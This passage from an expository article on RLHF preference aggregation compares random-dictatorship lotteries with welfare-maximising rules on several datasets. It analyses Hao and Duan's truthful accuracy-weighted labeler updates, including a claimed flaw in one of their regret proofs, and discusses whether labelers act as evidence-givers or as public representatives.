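| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 74.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 69.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 58.2% | 0.41 |

These losses are far smaller than the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute this to the absence of small groups with very strong preferences that the majority mildly opposes. They also note that people in the kidney and food data mostly agree on whether a feature is good or bad but differ in how much it matters, while people in the other two datasets also disagree on whether it is good or bad. This difference alone does not explain the order in the table, because the food data show a larger loss than Community Alignment.

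The majority margin predicts the order better. To see why, suppose everyone cares equally about every query, so the best system always follows the majority. On a query with majority margin $m$, the lottery achieves a fraction $m$ of the available gain, because it sometimes gives the minority's answer. Queries with larger margins also offer larger total gains, so the lottery's share of the best welfare is at least the average margin. In all four datasets, the share achieved is higher than the margin.

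The tests unfortunately omit a majority vote on each query, which is also strategyproof. It would lose nothing in the simplified case, but it would lose something with real people because they care more about some queries than others. Even so, it might well do better than the lottery on these data.

### Who ends up worse off

Individuals can lose a lot even when total welfare is high. In the Community Alignment data, some annotators would have been better off with a coin toss than with the system that maximises total welfare, and the same is true of pooled fitting and random dictatorship. When people's choices are nearly free of noise, random dictatorship spreads welfare most evenly in all four datasets, and pooled fitting is a distant second. Wojtowicz and colleagues present the comparison with pooled fitting in charts, and their table of welfare losses covers only random dictatorship.

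It makes sense that the lottery spreads welfare more evenly. If 80% of people favour one answer, a system that always gives that answer makes the other 20% lose every time. Under the lottery, the minority gets its answer a fifth of the time. Measured against a coin toss, the minority's loss and the majority's gain are both 60% as large as they would be if the system always gave the majority's answer.

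Pooled fitting should have the same impact as the lottery if labels have no noise and everyone supplies the same share of labels on every query. The difference in the charts suggests that one of these conditions does not hold in the tests, perhaps because different people labeled different comparisons.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested a rule that maximises total welfare but guarantees each person a minimum. This prevents the worst individual losses but lowers average welfare somewhat, mostly because of a small number of people whom the guarantee protects. The rule in effect gives these people extra weight, so labelers have a reason to appear worse off than they are, as one did under MaxMin-RLHF. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that maximising the welfare of the worst-off person is a special case of their rule, so the rule is not strategyproof in general.

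All these figures treat the recorded choices as honest, so they measure the loss from random dictatorship but not how much harm it prevents by removing the reason to lie. On the Community Alignment data, the lottery's 26% loss would be justified only if strategic labelers would otherwise cause a larger one. In the example with three labelers, Leila's lie against the welfare-maximising rule cut the total from 1.33 to 1, which is still more than the lottery's 0.89. Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that misreporting is not yet a major problem for chatbots, though they expect it to matter more as AI systems make higher-stakes decisions.

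### From recorded choices to votes

People can't vote on every query a chatbot will receive, so the developer has to infer most votes from weights fitted to a limited number of choices. These inferences can be wrong. Wojtowicz and colleagues added a check to the later version that tested the fitted weights on choices not used for fitting. The weights correctly predicted 88% of the kidney choices, 80% of the food choices, 75% of the Community Alignment choices and 60% of the Moral Machine choices.

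Some of these errors come from people's inconsistency. When the kidney study repeated a question, people changed their answer 6.9% of the time. But the Moral Machine weights seem to be very inaccurate. Their average log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from giving every answer a 50% chance. Errors in the weights can make people look more divided than they are, so the 41.8% loss on these data may be too high.

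The same check tested whether preferences are linear in the chosen features. Adding the square of each feature clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data. There, a system designed for linear preferences would lose about 1% of the welfare if the more complex model were correct. On the other datasets the loss was at most 4%. These results support the linear model for the features tested, but the check can't detect missing features. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only approximately if the features leave out something people care about, or if training changes the features. They also assume that the developer knows roughly which queries users will send.

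Inferring votes from noisy choices brings back a small reason to exaggerate. Someone who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it only 52.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If the developer takes the majority of 100 such choices as this person's vote, the vote is wrong about 31% of the time. The person can prevent this by always picking the preferred answer. If the difference is 1, the vote inferred from honest choices is almost never wrong, so exaggeration helps mainly when the labeler cares little which answer wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried to bound this kind of gain for the median rule, but Wojtowicz and colleagues give no such bound for votes inferred from a limited number of choices.

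The developer also must decide who takes part and how likely each person is to be drawn. Strategyproofness does not cover these decisions. With equal probabilities, a campaign group that signs up 50 more members gets 50 more chances in the lottery, even if all of them answer honestly. Wojtowicz and colleagues recognise that setting the probabilities gives the developer a lot of power, but they reply that developers who use pooled fitting already have this power because they choose the labelers, and that explicit probabilities at least let other people see and challenge the choice.

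## Weighting labelers by past accuracy when answers can be checked

Medians, majority votes and equal lotteries don't account for whether a labeler is usually right. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but some questions have a correct answer, such as whether a road is congested. A developer who eventually learns the answer can give more weight to labelers with a good record. Hao and Duan proposed a rule that does this and rewards honesty in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024). They extended it in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026).

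### Reports, weights and regret

Training runs in rounds, perhaps one a week. In each round, $N$ labelers see several pairs of responses and report how likely the first response in each pair is to be right. The platform takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it with direct preference optimization. The platform later learns which responses were right and updates the labelers' weights, which all start at 1.

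In the 2024 version, the platform learns the right answer from its customers' experience, while the 2026 version relies on physical records. For example, a navigation company could wait for data from the nearly 40,000 road sensors that California's transport department operates.

Labelers want influence or pay, which Hao and Duan represent by the sum of a labeler's weights over all rounds. The platform wants its averages close to the truth. If its average puts 70% on a response that turns out to be right, its loss is the squared error, $0.3^2=0.09$. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the most accurate labeler in hindsight. Under a good rule, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so regret per round approaches zero.

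### Why the usual rules fall short

Suppose one of three labelers always knows the answer and the other two are always certain of the wrong answer. An equal average puts one third on the right answer and loses 0.44 in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. The median matches the two wrong labelers and loses 1 in every round. It gives labelers no reason to lie if they want the result to be close to their own belief, but it never shifts weight toward the accurate labeler.

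Labelers who want weight may not be honest under the median either. In 2024, Hao and Duan assumed that only a labeler whose report is the median gets any weight. All labelers may then report the same arbitrary number, because anyone who reports a different one gets no weight. In the 2026 version, Hao and Duan drop this argument and object only to the median's regret.

Some crowdsourcing systems estimate the right answer from the labelers' reports alone, without checking the truth, and give more weight to labelers who agree with the estimate. Suppose such a system starts by assuming that each of three labelers is right 70% of the time, and two of them say "yes". If the third also says "yes", the system calculates a 93% probability that this labeler is right. If the third says "no", the probability is 30%. The third labeler therefore gets more weight by joining the majority, whatever they believe.

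A method called Hedge uses the true answer to update each labeler's weight, multiplying it by $e^{-\eta\,\times\,\text{squared error}}$, where $\eta$ sets how fast weights change. If labelers are honest, its regret grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$. But labelers can gain weight by exaggerating, because the exponential curve flattens as errors grow and so penalizes large errors too little.

### An update that makes honesty optimal

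Hao and Duan instead reduce the weight in direct proportion to the squared error:

$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\Big(1-\alpha\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m (r_{ij}-p_j)^2\Big).$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is labeler $i$'s report on question $j$, $p_j$ is 1 if the first response was right and 0 if not, $m$ is the number of questions in the round, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a labeler believes that the first response is right with probability $q$ and reports $r$, the labeler's expected squared error is

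$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only if the labeler reports $q$. Reporting honestly therefore gives the labeler the highest expected weight in the next round. The same holds for later rounds, because each new weight is a multiple of the last.

The table shows the expected weight after one question for a labeler who starts with a weight of 1 and is 80% sure that the first response is right. Both $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are 1, far higher than in practice, to make the differences visible.

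| Report | Expected weight under Hedge | Expected weight under the new update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.779 | 0.75 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.874 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.881 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.874 | 0.80 |

Under Hedge, this labeler does best by reporting about 90%.

Hao and Duan's contribution is to bring this approach to RLHF. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, had already shown that forecasters who want weight do best under this update by reporting their true beliefs. They also showed that squaring the error matters, because if the weight fell in proportion to the plain error, a forecaster who thinks rain is 49% likely would do best by reporting 0%. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, showed that forecasters can gain influence by misreporting under standard methods like Hedge, and constructed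 truthful alternatives whose regret per round approaches zero.

A labeler's influence on the average depends on their share of the total weight, and honesty does not always maximise the expected share. Suppose there are two labelers, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and one labeler is 80% sure while the other reports 100%. The first labeler's expected share after the round is 51.12% with an honest report and 51.16% with a report of 75%. Extra weight raises the first labeler's share more when the other labeler has just lost a lot of weight, so the first labeler gains by shifting their report towards that outcome. The gain is tiny here, and a smaller $\alpha$ reduces it further. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes rules that avoid the problem by making each expert's chance of being consulted, rather than an unscaled weight, a linear function of the loss.

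### How quickly the platform learns whom to trust

With $\alpha=\tfrac23\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

The proof tracks the total weight of all labelers. This total shrinks quickly if the labelers with the most weight keep making large errors, but it cannot fall below the weight of the best labeler. The platform's loss therefore cannot exceed the best labeler's by much.

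For five labelers and 500 rounds, the bound is about 60, or 0.12 per round. Reducing it to 0.012 per round takes 50,000 rounds. At one round a week, even 500 rounds would take almost ten years. The bound is also weak for short runs. A system that always answers 50% loses only 0.25 per round, and the bound does not fall below that until round 116.

Hao and Duan also bound how long a more accurate newcomer needs to overtake an established labeler. With five labelers and $T=500$, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of the established labeler's weight and has an expected squared error 0.1 lower may need about 430 rounds. If the platform instead started newcomers at a weight of 1, a labeler with a bad record could gain by rejoining under a new name, because existing labelers' weights fall over time.

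If the check gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the reports, labelers do best by moving their reports slightly towards 50%. With an error rate of 5%, a labeler who is 80% sure should report 77%. Hao and Duan prove that the best report never differs from the labeler's belief by more than $\epsilon$ and that the bound on regret per round rises by at most $2\epsilon$. This result does not cover a check whose errors systematically favour certain labelers, because those errors would not be independent of the reports.

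### Asking one labeler per round

Asking everyone may cost too much, so Hao and Duan also consider a platform that draws one labeler per round, with probability proportional to weight, and uses only that labeler's report. If the platform draws labeler $i$, whose chance of selection was $\theta_i$ and whose loss is $\ell_i$, it updates a score $\gamma_i$ and then the weight:

$$\gamma_i\leftarrow\gamma_i\Big(1-\alpha\,\frac{\ell_i(1-\alpha/\theta_i)}{\theta_i}\Big),\qquad w_i=(1-\beta)\gamma_i+\beta.$$

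Dividing by $\theta_i$ makes up for how rarely the platform draws some labelers. The constant $\beta$ keeps every labeler's chance of selection above zero. The paper states a regret bound of $2\sqrt{7NT\ln N}$. With five labelers, this version would need about 31 times as many rounds to match the per-round bound of the full version.

However, this bound does not hold in general. Suppose one of five labelers always reports 90% for the response they favour and is right 90% of the time, while the other four always report 50%. The first labeler's expected loss is 0.09, and each of the others' is 0.25. Over a million rounds, the theorem implies a regret of at most 0.015 per round. But the scores keep shrinking while $\beta$ stays fixed, and after roughly 320,000 rounds even the best labeler's score is below $\beta$. In the second half of the run, the platform picks labelers almost uniformly, so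 its regret averages more than 0.06 per round over the whole run. The error is in a step of the proof that replaces $1/N$ with $2\beta/N$ as an upper bound. The proof justifies this step by noting that $\beta$ is at most 1/2, but the step requires $\beta$ to be at least 1/2. The platform could avoid the drift by choosing a labeler uniformly at random in a small, fixed share of its draws.

### Simulations and a radio test

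The 2024 paper tested the full version on simulated labelers who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and it generated both the labelers' preferences and the right answers at random. Regret per round approached zero under the new update but not under equal averaging or the median.

In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan simulated five labelers with 20 questions per round. The best labeler's reports were within 0.1 of the truth, and the worst labeler's were off by about 0.8. After 500 rounds, the best labeler had over 90% of the total weight. When the platform asked only one labeler per round, it had a close to 80% chance of choosing the best one after 2,500 rounds. The best labeler made almost no errors, so the drift towards uniform selection could not show up in this test.

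When Hao and Duan compared methods using 50 simulated labelers, regret per round did not fall with Hedge, the median or the method that estimates the truth from agreement. The result for Hedge is puzzling because, with 500 rounds and the learning rate they used, a labeler who is 80% sure would do best by reporting 80.04%, and lies that small could not keep regret from falling. The paper does not describe how the simulated labelers misreported.

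Hao and Duan also fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 to say whether a radio channel was busy or idle. The data covered about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions over four channels. The labelers' beliefs came from radio measurements of varying quality, so the test did not involve people deciding whether to lie. Training took 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples.

The new update had the highest win rate in every comparison. The median came second, ahead of Hedge, the agreement-based method, a Bayesian estimate of accuracy and a recent weighted-voting method. The ranking was the same for larger versions of GPT-2, and the new update still beat the median with 15 and 25 labelers. The paper defines the win rate as the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong. This ignores questions that only the original model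 gets right, so a model can have a high win rate without improving overall.

### Labelers who want more than weight

The guarantee assumes that labelers care only about their weight. Suppose a driver who lives on Route A wants less traffic there, and so reports a 100% chance of congestion when they believe it is 20%. If the driver has a fifth of the total weight, the platform's estimate rises by 16 percentage points. With five labelers and 500 rounds, the lie lowers the driver's expected weight by about 3%, which the driver may readily accept in return for less traffic.

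Kleine Buening and colleagues study this second kind of labeler, who cares about the policy. Hao and Duan's 2024 model gives labelers no stake in the result, but their motivating example also fits the second kind better. In it, a user gives extreme ratings to pull the overall rating towards their own opinion.

There is some evidence that people lie for pay. Hao and Duan cite studies in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid tasks. They also cite weather forecasters who overstate small chances of rain, and suggest they do so to gain influence. Roughgarden and Schrijvers instead attribute the habit to the public's dislike of unexpected rain. A forecaster who wants to please the public may accept a lower weight based on accuracy.

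### Evidence about a fact, or a say in the decision

Whether more accurate labelers should have more influence depends on why the developer wants their feedback. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers: extending the designers' own judgements to new cases, providing evidence about some matter, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. Labelers' evidence matters because of what they know, but their authority to represent the public depends on who they are.

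Weighting labelers by past accuracy is suitable when their feedback is evidence about facts. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, Coyne recommends choosing labelers for their expertise and possibly excluding others. Reducing a labeler's weight after each error makes this selection gradually.

The same update would leave a minority with almost no influence on a matter of taste. Suppose 80% of customers prefer short answers, and the platform treats each customer's preference as the truth. One labeler always reports 100% for the short answer and another always reports 0%, both honestly stating their own taste. With five labelers, the second labeler's weight is less than a ten-millionth of the first's after 500 rounds. To keep their weight, labelers would have to predict what customers like, which is useful if the developer wants a forecast of public taste.

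Medians and votes suit labelers with authority, because a labeler does not lose influence by disagreeing with a reference answer. Coyne advises against checking such labelers against the designers' answers or against each other, and says they should be a random, representative sample of the public. To settle their disagreements, Coyne starts with majority rule, especially when people who lose on one issue can win on another. Coyne also notes that people may accept the authority of a randomly chosen group more readily than that of one randomly chosen person. This may be a reason not to let a single randomly drawn labeler decide, even though a random draw protects minorities better than a majority vote.

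Accuracy is not always the right standard, even when a question involves a checkable fact. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but whether the chatbot should refuse is a political decision, and Coyne thinks the public should have a say in it. Coyne therefore recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question.

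If labelers care about the policy and no answer can be checked, the developer could still charge them under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme described earlier. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that a version of this scheme still guarantees honesty and the highest welfare when labelers report probabilities. They suggest that a government could enforce the charges through taxes, or that a large company could do so through its payments to labelers.
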